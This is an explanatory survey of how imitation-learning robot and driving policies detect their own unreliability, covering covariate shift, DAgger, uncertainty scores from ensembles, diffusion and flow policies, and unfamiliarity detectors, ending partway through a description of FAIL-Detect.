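# Imitation learning systems that are aware of their own limitations: how they detect unreliability, and how far that reaches

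## How imitation learning works and where it becomes unreliable

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task by copying recorded examples of an expert doing it. Engineers use them mainly for robots and vehicles, where showing the right behaviour is often far easier than programming it. A system trained this way tends to work in situations that resemble the examples but can fail badly in others, and the basic method gives no sign of which kind of situation the system is in. Research on imitation learners that are aware of their own limitations uses "aware" only to mean that the system computes, while running, a quantity that is meant to rise when its actions become unreliable, and responds sensibly when it does.

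A demonstration is a recording of an expert, usually a person, performing a task. At each time step, it pairs an observation (what the sensors registered) with an action (what the expert did). The system uses many such pairs to learn a policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that replicate the behaviour directly and methods that first infer the objective behind it. Direct replication is called behaviour cloning. It is plain supervised learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the policy until its output for a recorded observation is close to the recorded action.

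### A van that learned to keep its lane

The best-known early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used to steer a converted Chevrolet van from the late 1980s on. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the version that learned from a human driver. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it to a network with five hidden units and 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to predict the person's steering direction from the current image. After roughly five minutes, it could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour (the van's top speed), even on stretches of road that weren't in the training run.

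A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so recordings of human driving contain no images of a van that has drifted to one side and no examples of steering back. Pomerleau recognized this problem before he trained on human driving. *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, describes training the network on 1,200 simulated road images and warns that the training examples must include recoveries as well as accurate driving. When he later trained on human driving, Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It made 14 shifted copies of every real image, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering target for each.

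This worked because the main error in lane keeping is sideways displacement, and simple geometry gives both the displaced image and the right correction. Few tasks allow this. When a robot arm has just knocked over a cup, for example, no formula produces both the image of the mess and the expert's response to it.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

ALVINN's problem is generally called covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those that arise when the policy acts. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A policy breaks that assumption because each of its actions helps determine the next observation. A small steering error puts the van slightly off centre, where there is less training data, so the next error will probably be larger. This growth in error from one step to the next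 is called compounding error.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly errors can compound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability e per step in the situations the expert visits. Then the policy's expected extra cost over the whole task can be on the order of eT². The probability that the policy departs from the expert at some point is at most eT. After a departure, it may be in states that nobody demonstrated, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs up to T.

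Imitation learning can become more reliable if the expert also supplies the correct action in the states that the learner itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the extra cost is then at most ueT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are recoverable, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

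With e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is four seconds of driving at ALVINN's 25 images a second, the quadratic bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 wrong steps per run. The linear bound, with u = 1, is 0.1, or one wrong step in every ten runs. Ten is an upper limit, but not an absurdly pessimistic one. Ross and colleagues quote an exact result, due to Kääriäinen, for a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction becomes the next input. The expected number of mistakes in that problem is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2, or about 4.7 for these values.

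The two bounds do not use quite the same e, which is easy to miss. In the quadratic bound e is the error rate on the expert's states, and behaviour cloning drives that number down directly. In the linear bound it is the error rate on the learner's own states, which is harder to make small and needs different data. The algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose for collecting such data is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

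1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act and record the states it reaches. (In early rounds the expert may control a fraction of the steps, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.)
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
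5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation.

The expert has to spend time labeling every state from every round. Later variants let the system or a human supervisor decide when the expert should step in.

### How later theory changed the picture

Later work has questioned both parts of the quadratic argument. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert. The older analysis bounds this chance by eT, so the bound grows with the length of the task, but e results from training and can itself depend on T. The paper shows that if training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action, the chance of any departure over a whole run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations,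 with no factor of T. The proof uses the fact that the learner's and expert's runs are identical until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether it is measured on the expert's trajectories or the learner's. Multiplying this chance by T, the largest total penalty possible in a run, gives a total that is linear in T without further help from the expert. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert, on a normalised scale, did not widen as tasks got longer.

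The theorem holds only if the set of policies that training can choose from contains the expert's policy, the policy shares its parameters across time steps (as nearly all practical ones do), and the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T. Human demonstrators are not deterministic, and nobody can verify that a given neural network can represent a human's policy exactly. The theorem also does not improve the worst case for a finished policy whose error rate is already fixed. At e = 0.001 and T = 100, it is still 10.

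*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a contrary result that bears more directly on robots. The analyses above count how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. If actions are chess moves or words, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. If they are joint angles or steering angles, the learner is always slightly off, and what matters is how these small errors grow. The paper constructs systems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in T, than its error on the expert's data, even though the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out if left alone. The proof uses two candidate systems, each with its own expert, that the demonstrations are not enough to tell apart. Corrections that steady one system destabilise the other.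 Always outputting zero would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert.

The theorem does not apply in the same form to policies that are non-smooth, that depend on more than the current state, or whose randomness varies strongly from state to state. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids it in the worst case. In a simulation of the hard case, ordinary behaviour cloning compounded its errors. A policy that generates its actions from random noise did better, and executing actions in blocks of four or eight helped further. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy, which suggests how artificial the construction is. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) explores another approach,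 which rounds continuous actions to a finite set and controls the resulting rounding error.

These theorems describe worst cases over whole classes of problems, and their conditions are hard to check, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how reliable a particular policy will be on a particular road. In practice, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is acting, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy reaches. Often nobody can determine this before deployment, so it has to be checked while the system runs.

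### The policies in use in 2026

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once from a single observation. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the policy predicts again. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) predicts 16 steps, of which the robot executes eight. Almost all behaviour cloning for robots now uses chunks. The usual explanation for why they help, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) restates and tests, is that making fewer decisions per task gives errors fewer chances to compound. This explanation is probably incomplete, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports matching the performance of chunks without using them, both in simulation and on real robots. Chunks also make failures harder to catch,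 because the policy receives no new observations between predictions and the robot continues a bad chunk unless something else interrupts it.

Diffusion and flow policies address a weakness already seen in ALVINN. At a fork in the road, its network could output two very different directions at once, and Pomerleau reports that the steering command then often oscillated between them. A network trained to minimise squared error would do worse, because it would steer for the average of the two directions, straight at the divide. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) describes this fault in the simplest type of action output in current robot models, which tends towards the mean of several valid actions even where that mean is physically impossible. A diffusion or flow policy turns random noise into an action chunk in several steps. In the flow version, training takes a demonstrated chunk A and a noise sample z,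 forms the mixture (1 − τ)z + τA with τ between 0 and 1, and fits the network to the direction A − z, from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction; *ScaleVLA* uses four steps. One noise sample can lead to a left turn and another to a right turn. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that the noise fully determines the chunk when the observation and solver settings are fixed, so sampling repeatedly for one observation shows how much the policy's actions vary there.

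A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pre-trained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* identifies Google's RT-2, from July 2023, as the first VLA and says most current robot models derive from its basic architecture. RT-2 had billions of parameters, and *ScaleVLA* has since reached 552 billion. Most of a VLA is a backbone that processes images and language, and an action head converts the backbone's output into actions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares heads that output discrete action tokens, heads that regress the action directly and heads that use flow matching. *KerColle* (2026) calls flow matching the dominant choice.

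Companies have begun to use VLAs outside the laboratory. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nomagic's claim that its VLA halved the human interventions that robots caused in live warehouses. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 reached 96% success in a factory trial with humanoid robots, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), though that article is a machine-written summary of another outlet's story. A success rate does not show whether anything flagged the failures as they happened. Pre-training on web data lets a VLA handle a wider range of objects and instructions, but if its action head learns from demonstrations by supervised learning, it is still subject to covariate shift, as the van was.

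### Three uncertainties on one road

Suppose a car learned to drive from recordings made in a city, and one evening it turns onto a narrow mountain road. A fallen branch lies in the middle of the lane, with room to pass on either side. Further on, the car's detector reports a pedestrian that may only be a shadow.

The uncertainty on the mountain road is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant training data. No demonstration resembles this road, so the policy has to extrapolate, and its output may be fine or may steer the car off the road. Training on recordings from mountain roads would reduce this uncertainty.

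The branch introduces aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation that more data would not remove. If human drivers pass on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a million more recordings will still show an even split. Either side is fine, so the policy should pick one and keep to it. But a monitor that treats any spread in the policy's possible actions as a warning sign will raise an alarm at the branch. It is often hard for a monitor to distinguish this harmless spread from spread that comes from gaps in what the policy has learned.

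In the pedestrian case, the policy may have all the training it needs, including thousands of examples of braking for people and of driving on along an empty road. The doubt is about whether the observation describes the world correctly, which is input uncertainty. The policy can be unable to detect such an error from its inputs. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) gives an example from simulated robot arms. If the position reading for an object is off by a constant amount, then until the gripper makes contact, the policy receives exactly the inputs it would receive from an accurate reading of an object that had moved. The observation looks familiar and the action suits it, even though the object is somewhere else.

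An imitation learning system therefore has two tasks. The first is to notice that its policy is unreliable, from the policy's actions, inputs or record of past failures, and to stop, slow down or ask for help in time. The second is to act well on inputs that may be wrong, for instance by slowing down for a possible pedestrian without braking hard for every shadow. *Driving Through Ghosts*, a 2020 driving paper by Bühler and colleagues, described work on this second task as "still relatively limited". A monitor for the first task can often be added to a finished policy, but the second requires a policy that receives the uncertainty of a detection as an input and has learned how to use it.

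## Doubt measured from the policy's own actions

The most direct way to detect unreliability is to examine the policy's output. If a policy retrained on the same demonstrations would choose a very different action for the current observation, the demonstrations probably did not determine what to do there. Most methods in this family express this doubt as a number, which the system compares with a threshold at every decision. Computing the number takes anywhere from almost no time to several seconds, depending on the method.

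### Classifier confidence

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the policy was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of actions and returned a confidence with each choice. The system acted on its own when the confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise paused to request a demonstration. The threshold started at infinity, so the teacher chose every action at first, and the system took over as demonstrations accumulated. In a simulated driving task, the system needed fewer demonstrations when it requested them than when the teacher decided which ones to give.

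Confidence takes almost no extra computation, but it mostly detects ambiguity, where the demonstrations contain different actions for similar observations. It can fail badly in states that resemble no demonstration. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers output their highest confidence at the centre. Chernova and Veloso therefore also required the nearest demonstration to be closer than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations before the system could act alone.

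Their system requests more demonstrations when a state is ambiguous. This helps if the first demonstrations were inconsistent by accident, but not if both demonstrated actions are correct.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble gives a better sign of missing data. Its members learn from the same demonstrations, so they tend to agree near those demonstrations and disagree elsewhere, where no data constrains them. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) applies this to DAgger training. It lets the learner act only if the variance of the members' actions is below a limit (the doubt rule) and their mean action is close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule). A robot working alone can use only the doubt rule, since the discrepancy rule needs the expert's action.

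Menda and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated pendulum. They trained ten networks and set each rule's limit so that the learner could act in the same fraction of states. Those states lay around the demonstrations under the doubt rule but were scattered under the discrepancy rule, and some of the scattered ones were dangerous states where the learner and expert agreed by chance. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt rule also produced a better learner for the same drop in the combined score of learner and expert.

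The compute needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size. The method also assumes that the expert mostly does things one way and that unfamiliar states are the risky ones. The second assumption fails if the task requires working close to danger.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. If it stays on at run time, each pass through the network uses a slightly different set of weights, and the outputs vary. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, drew 20 outputs per camera image from a driving network, sorted them into bins, and computed

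U = (TD × H × VR + λ × SD)²

H is the entropy of the binned outputs (how evenly they spread over the bins), VR is the share of outputs outside the most common bin, and SD is the average distance from that bin. TD measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous time step. The first three factors were too noisy to use separately, so Cui and colleagues multiplied them. They chose the rest of the formula by trial as well. When the sum of U over a short window passed a threshold, their system (UAIL) gave control to a human.

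Cui and colleagues tested the score on a network that had learned from two hours of human driving in one simulated town and now drove in another. They checked whether the score rose within a few time steps before the car collided with something, crossed into the opposite lane or drove onto the kerb. They report that it predicted these infractions reliably, though they picked test cases where the network drove poorly. Left turns, right turns and straight driving also each needed a different threshold. With 20 passes per image, the system processed about three images a second, but the same computer was also running the simulator.

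Dropout avoids training several networks but may give a poorer estimate of uncertainty. Menda and colleagues fitted a wavy curve from eight points using dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose error bars widen away from the data. The ensemble, trained for 300 rounds, looked more like the Gaussian process than the dropout network did after 2,400. This is a comparison by eye on a toy problem, so it doesn't settle much. A more practical obstacle today is that many large pre-trained policies were trained without dropout, and switching it on afterwards may damage them.

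### When the demonstrators disagree and are all right

If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle like the fallen branch at position −1 and half at +1, the mean action is 0 and the variance is ½ × (−1)² + ½ × (+1)² = 1. More demonstrations would leave the variance at 1.

Nguyen and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, describe a problem for a learner that requests help whenever its uncertainty is high. If two teachers prefer different but equally good actions, a learner that correctly imitates both looks highly uncertain. It will keep requesting help whatever the teachers answer. An engineer cannot fix this by raising the threshold to the teachers' own level of variation, because that level is unknown.

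An ensemble's variance at the obstacle depends on what kind of policy its members are. Networks that minimise squared error will all output something close to 0, the average of the two routes, so their variance is almost zero and the doubt rule lets the car drive into the obstacle. If the members are diffusion policies that have all learned both routes, drawing one action from each gives a variance of about 1, and the monitor raises an alarm although nothing is wrong.

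Splitting the variance of an ensemble's actions into two parts helps show whether its members lack data. The total variance equals the average variance within each member plus the variance between the members' means. With left coded as −1 and right as +1, if two members have seen plenty of data and both learned to go left and right equally often, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the variance between them is 0. If two members on an unfamiliar road instead go left 90% of the time and right 90% of the time, respectively, their means are −0.8 and +0.8. The variance within each is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the variance between them is 0.64. The total is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell which pair lacks data.

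Comparing means is still too crude, because a member that passes on either side with equal probability has the same mean as one that always drives straight at the obstacle. A better measure compares whole distributions by taking the entropy of the members' pooled distribution and subtracting the average entropy of the individual members. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two well-trained members and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the two on the unfamiliar road. The result is the mutual information between the action and the model's weights, a standard definition of epistemic uncertainty.

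Epistemic uncertainty is hard to compute for a generative policy, which provides samples of its distribution but no formula for it. The samples are noisy, so even identical ensemble members can appear to disagree. If two members each split evenly between the actions −1 and +1, the means of eight samples from each will typically differ by about 0.5. Nguyen and Daumé found this effect in their experiments. With too few samples, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose during training when it should have fallen. They stopped using uncertainty as the trigger and instead trained their learner to predict whether it would make progress on the task.

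### Using the structure of diffusion policies

Diffusion policies allow a different test, which needs only one model. In training, such a policy receives a demonstrated action chunk with noise added and learns to predict that noise. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, repeat this exercise at run time on the chunk that the policy has just generated:

L(o, a) = average over ε and t of ‖ε − f(o, √α × a + √(1 − α) × ε, t)‖²

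Here o is the observation, a the generated chunk, ε a sample of random noise, f the network that predicts the noise, t the noise level and α the share of the chunk that remains at that level. Some versions of diffusion predict a quantity other than the noise, with the same effect. If L stays above a chosen quantile of the losses on the training data for several consecutive steps, the system requests an expert.

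At the obstacle, the policy has seen many demonstrations of both routes, so it can remove the noise from either one and L stays low. Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulated navigation task with a clockwise and a counter-clockwise path around a circle. Where the paths divide, the variance of an ensemble was high, as it is in unfamiliar regions, but the diffusion loss stayed low. They then trained policies on simulated stacking, pushing and plugging until each succeeded about half the time, and tested whether the score predicted the failures. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was on average 42.7% higher than that of the action variance across five diffusion policies. Using one model instead of five also made the whole training loop several times faster.

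But the network that produces the action is also used to score it. Training never includes unfamiliar inputs, so nothing in it forces the network's loss to be large on them. Lee and colleagues show that the loss usually does rise on such inputs in the tasks they tested, but this could differ in other tasks.

Another single-model signal compares a policy's current predictions with those it made a moment earlier. Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the next prediction. The last eight actions of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sample a batch of chunks at each of the two times and measure the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlap. Their score, STAC, sums these distances from the start of the run,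 so it also catches jitter that is only slightly above normal at each step. Because STAC compares distributions, a policy that stays evenly split between left and right scores close to zero, while one that switches back and forth between them scores high.

STAC adds little delay if the chunks can be sampled in parallel, but it only works if they overlap, so it has nothing to compare when a robot executes every chunk to the end. It also misses consistent mistakes. If the policy confidently places an object in the wrong location, or stalls and keeps predicting the same motion, successive chunks agree and the score stays low. Agia and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, a general vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. Together the two monitors caught over 97% of failures in the tests, 18% more than either caught alone. The vision-language model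 took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it is better suited to detecting a lack of progress than an imminent accident, such as the robot knocking something over.

### Velocity-field disagreement

Flow policies make it possible to compare whole distributions without estimating them from samples. Two ensemble members that predict the same direction, or velocity, at every point between noise and chunk produce the same distribution of actions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, turn this into a score, velocity-field disagreement:

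u(o) = average over z and over pairs i ≠ j of (1/N) × Σ [τ/(1 − τ)] × ‖vᵢ(x, o) − vⱼ(x, o)‖²

The sum runs over the N steps from noise (τ = 0) towards the finished chunk (τ = 1). Member i starts from the noise sample z and follows its own velocities vᵢ, reaching a point x at each step. Member j predicts a velocity at the same point x. The weight τ/(1 − τ) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at τ = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the chunk is almost complete.

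The weight comes from a theorem by Römer and colleagues. They prove that, for exact velocity fields and under regularity conditions, the weighted sum, taken as an integral, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over pairs, this divergence is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information. The working score uses trained networks instead of exact fields and a few steps instead of the integral, so the theorem motivates the score but does not guarantee that these results hold for it.

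In the obstacle example, halfway along the path at x = 0, the partly formed action favors neither side. The correct velocity there is the expected final position minus x, divided by 1 − τ. Two members that have learned the even split both predict 0/0.5 = 0, so they add nothing to the score. The two members from the unfamiliar road predict −0.8/0.5 = −1.6 and +0.8/0.5 = +1.6, which adds a squared difference of about 10. Identical members score exactly zero for every noise sample, so this method avoids the sampling error that Nguyen and Daumé encountered and should need few samples.

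To test the score, Römer and colleagues took three pre-trained policies with 550 million to 6 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one twice on the same data in shuffled order. They set alarm thresholds from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. Over two simulated benchmarks and a real robot with unfamiliar objects in the background, the score's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 72%, compared with 64% for the best other method they tried. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. The score raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar inputs. A policy can often cope with a strange background, but a detector can't identify those cases from the inputs alone.

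The same score can direct the collection of new demonstrations, a procedure Römer and colleagues call SAVE:

1. Compute the disagreement for the first camera view of many possible starting situations in each task.
2. Average it by task, and draw a task at random with more weight on the uncertain ones.
3. Within that task, pick the starting situation with the highest disagreement and have an expert demonstrate from there.
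4. After a batch of demonstrations, fine-tune all ensemble members on a mixture of old and new data, and start again.

The random draw matters because always choosing the most uncertain situation would use up the demonstrations on a few unusual cases. On a real arm that placed bowls, stacked them and put a Lego brick in a drawer, 150 demonstrations chosen this way led to an average success rate of 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method. In simulation, the lead in final success rate was smaller, between 1.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Choosing the right task contributed more than choosing the right starting situation. One weakness is that the first view may look easy when the hard part, such as a delicate contact, comes later.

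### Replacing the ensemble with one model

Nobody can afford to pre-train a large robot policy five times just to measure disagreement. Fine-tuning several copies of one pre-trained model is cheaper, but each copy takes up memory and has to run at every decision. The copies also share whatever they learned in pre-training, so they can all agree on a mistake that comes from there. Römer and colleagues measured how much accuracy their score loses on the real robot as they cut its cost:

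| Models compared | Noise samples | Points checked on each path | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned copies | 8 | 4 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 8 | 4 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 8 | 1 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One model and a randomly altered version of it | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

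Cutting the noise samples from eight to one lowers performance by only two points, as expected for a score that does not rely on sampling to cancel out harmless variation. The method in the last row needs no second round of training. Several works from 2026 build on this kind of shortcut, including *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026).

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make random alterations the whole method. For selected weight matrices W of the policy, they create altered versions

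Wₖ = W + (σ/√d) × Aₖ × Bₖᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix and σ sets the strength of the change. Aₖ and Bₖ are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each, so their product takes far less memory than a full matrix of changes. The original and four altered versions then each predict a chunk from the same observation and the same starting noise. The score is the variance of the five predictions, averaged over all actions in the chunk and all dimensions of each action. Each alteration stays fixed for the whole run, and the robot always executes the original's prediction.

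Sharing the starting noise removes most of the variation between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but some can remain. If the noise lies close to the boundary between the two routes, a tiny change in the weights can switch the action chunk from one route to the other. The variance of the final actions will then be large even though the model's distribution has hardly changed.

Lee and Har tested the method with π0.5, a flow-based VLA, on 6,000 simulated runs of LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with moved objects, changed scenes or altered object appearance. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. Altering the weights gave an average of 0.866. Keeping the weights fixed and drawing five different noise samples gave 0.814 and did worse in all 12 groups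 of tests, although its alarms came somewhat earlier. This supports the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric spread, but the gap is modest, so on these tasks the plain spread of actions already provides much of the information. Both methods did poorly when the objects in one set of tasks had moved. The policy succeeded in only 21% of those runs, and the AUROC was 0.640 with altered weights and 0.484 with different noise.

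The method does not guarantee that the altered models are plausible. A trained ensemble member fits the demonstrations, but a randomly altered network may not, so the method depends on a suitable strength σ. Lee and Har call their method training-free, but they chose σ from labelled runs that included failures. The best value in simulation was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for another model. On a real arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 to put a cup in a box, they used 20 successes and 10 failures to choose σ. The best value they tried was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. In the final test, where the cup had a new colour, the method reached 0.862, which Lee and Har compare with 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The test covered a single task in a fixed workspace, where anything unfamiliar is more likely to indicate a problem.

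A more principled substitute is to estimate how much the weights could change and still fit the training data. The Laplace approximation represents this uncertainty as a bell curve centred on the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights well there, and wide where the loss is nearly flat. For large models, engineers usually apply it only to the last layer and treat the rest of the network as certain. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how this uncertainty carries through the steps of a flow policy to the final action chunk.

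An earlier method, BayesDiff, gets this step wrong when applied to flow policies. Suppose generation takes T steps, each of which moves the chunk by 1/T of the predicted velocity, and an error in the weights shifts every velocity by an amount with variance s². The weights are the same throughout, so the T small shifts all point the same way and add up to one full shift, with variance s². BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the shifts largely cancel and the variance is T × s²/T² = s²/T. (This leaves out how each shift changes later velocities, which the full proof includes.) The policy therefore appears more certain when it uses more steps to compute its actions more accurately, even though the error in the weights is the same.

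Coherent Moment Propagation corrects this by also tracking how the partly formed chunk depends on the weights. Its main accuracy test compared estimates with the variance over 6,000 sets of weights drawn from the bell curve. On three simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff's estimates were 6% to 23% of that variance, while the new method's were within 0.2% of it. This shows that the calculation is faithful to the Laplace approximation, but not that the approximation captures what the policy has failed to learn.

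Another experiment suggests that a last-layer approximation can miss much of a policy's uncertainty. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 the same scene with a specific, a default or a vague instruction. Success should fall and uncertainty should rise as the wording gets vaguer, but every estimator based on the ordinary last layer stayed almost flat. This is probably because the last layer receives only the information needed to predict a velocity, and by then the network has discarded most of the difference between the instructions. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also fed the policy's internal summary of the images and instruction into the uncertainty calculation, without changing the actions, uncertainty rose with vagueness for all but one of the estimators.

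With this addition, the better of the method's two variants detected failures with 79% accuracy on nine simulated tasks that the policy had not trained on. On another benchmark, ensembles of two separately trained policies still did better. The method saves a lot of memory. For one VLA, storing the weights' uncertainty takes 75 megabytes, while a second copy of the policy would take 1.2 gigabytes. But the method is slow. At every step it sends 2D + 1 test points through the network, where D is the number of values in a chunk. For chunks of 10 actions with seven values each, that is 141 points and 1.85 seconds per decision on a data-centre GPU. For chunks of 50 actions, it is 701 points and 3.38 seconds. The fastest single-model estimator that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed took half a second. A rougher score can be much faster. Römer and colleagues needed 29 milliseconds for one altered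 copy, though the two groups used different settings. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues recommend their method mainly for choosing demonstrations offline, and for robots where missing a failure would do more harm than deciding slowly.

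## Unfamiliarity measured against the training data

A system can also check for unreliability before the policy chooses an action, by measuring how far the current observation lies from those in the demonstrations. A large distance means the policy has to extrapolate. This score avoids the problem of the fallen branch. If the demonstrations include many branches, the score stays low whichever side the demonstrators chose. It also needs only one policy. But it is useful only if the policy tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs and succeed on familiar ones.

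It isn't obvious how to measure an observation's distance from the demonstrations. If a cloud dims the light in a kitchen, nearly every pixel of the camera image changes, but the right action stays the same. Moving a cup five centimetres changes few pixels, yet the old action now misses the cup. Detection methods therefore differ mainly in how they represent an observation before comparing it with the demonstrations.

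### Reconstruction error

An early approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on images from the demonstrations learns to compress images of that kind and tends to rebuild other images badly. The squared difference between an image and its rebuilt version can serve as the unfamiliarity score. Richter and Roy applied this idea to robot navigation in 2017. In 2018, Amini and colleagues built a driving network around a variational autoencoder, whose code is a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers.

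*SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) extends the check to predicted future states, so the robot can stop before it reaches an unfamiliar one. The system has a policy, a dynamics network that predicts how an action changes the state, and an autoencoder trained to remove noise from demonstrated states. At every step, it runs the policy forward through several predicted states and averages the autoencoder's error across them. The robot stops if the average exceeds a threshold. However, the dynamics network learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, so its predictions are probably least accurate in the unfamiliar states that the check is meant to catch.

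Reconstruction error reveals unfamiliar images only if the autoencoder rebuilds them badly, and large pre-trained autoencoders often rebuild them well. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pre-trained video autoencoder, to sort videos from a robot that reads industrial gauges into good readings, known failures and unfamiliar conditions such as glare. With thresholds at the 90% level, pixel reconstruction error classified only 40% to 49% of each group correctly, when random guessing would get about a third. The tokenizer had been trained so well for reconstruction that it rebuilt even failure videos with little error. A different score, which compared the predicted code of the next frame with the actual code, classified about 91% of each group correctly.

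### Density scores in the policy's features

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which scores how unusual the combination of image embeddings and the robot's joint and gripper readings is, without using raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that the policy's image encoder already produces from each camera image, and the rest of the policy uses it to compute an action. FAIL-Detect learns to score from successful demonstrations only. It uses successful runs of the policy to set its alarm threshold, which varies over the course of a run.

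Their most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a second flow model that runs from observations to noise:

1. In training, take an embedding O from the demonstrations and a noise sample Z, and teach a network f to predict the direction Z − O at points on the line between them.
2. At run time, start from the current embedding and take one full step in the predicted direction, to O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length of the result, ‖O + f(O, 0)‖², as the score.

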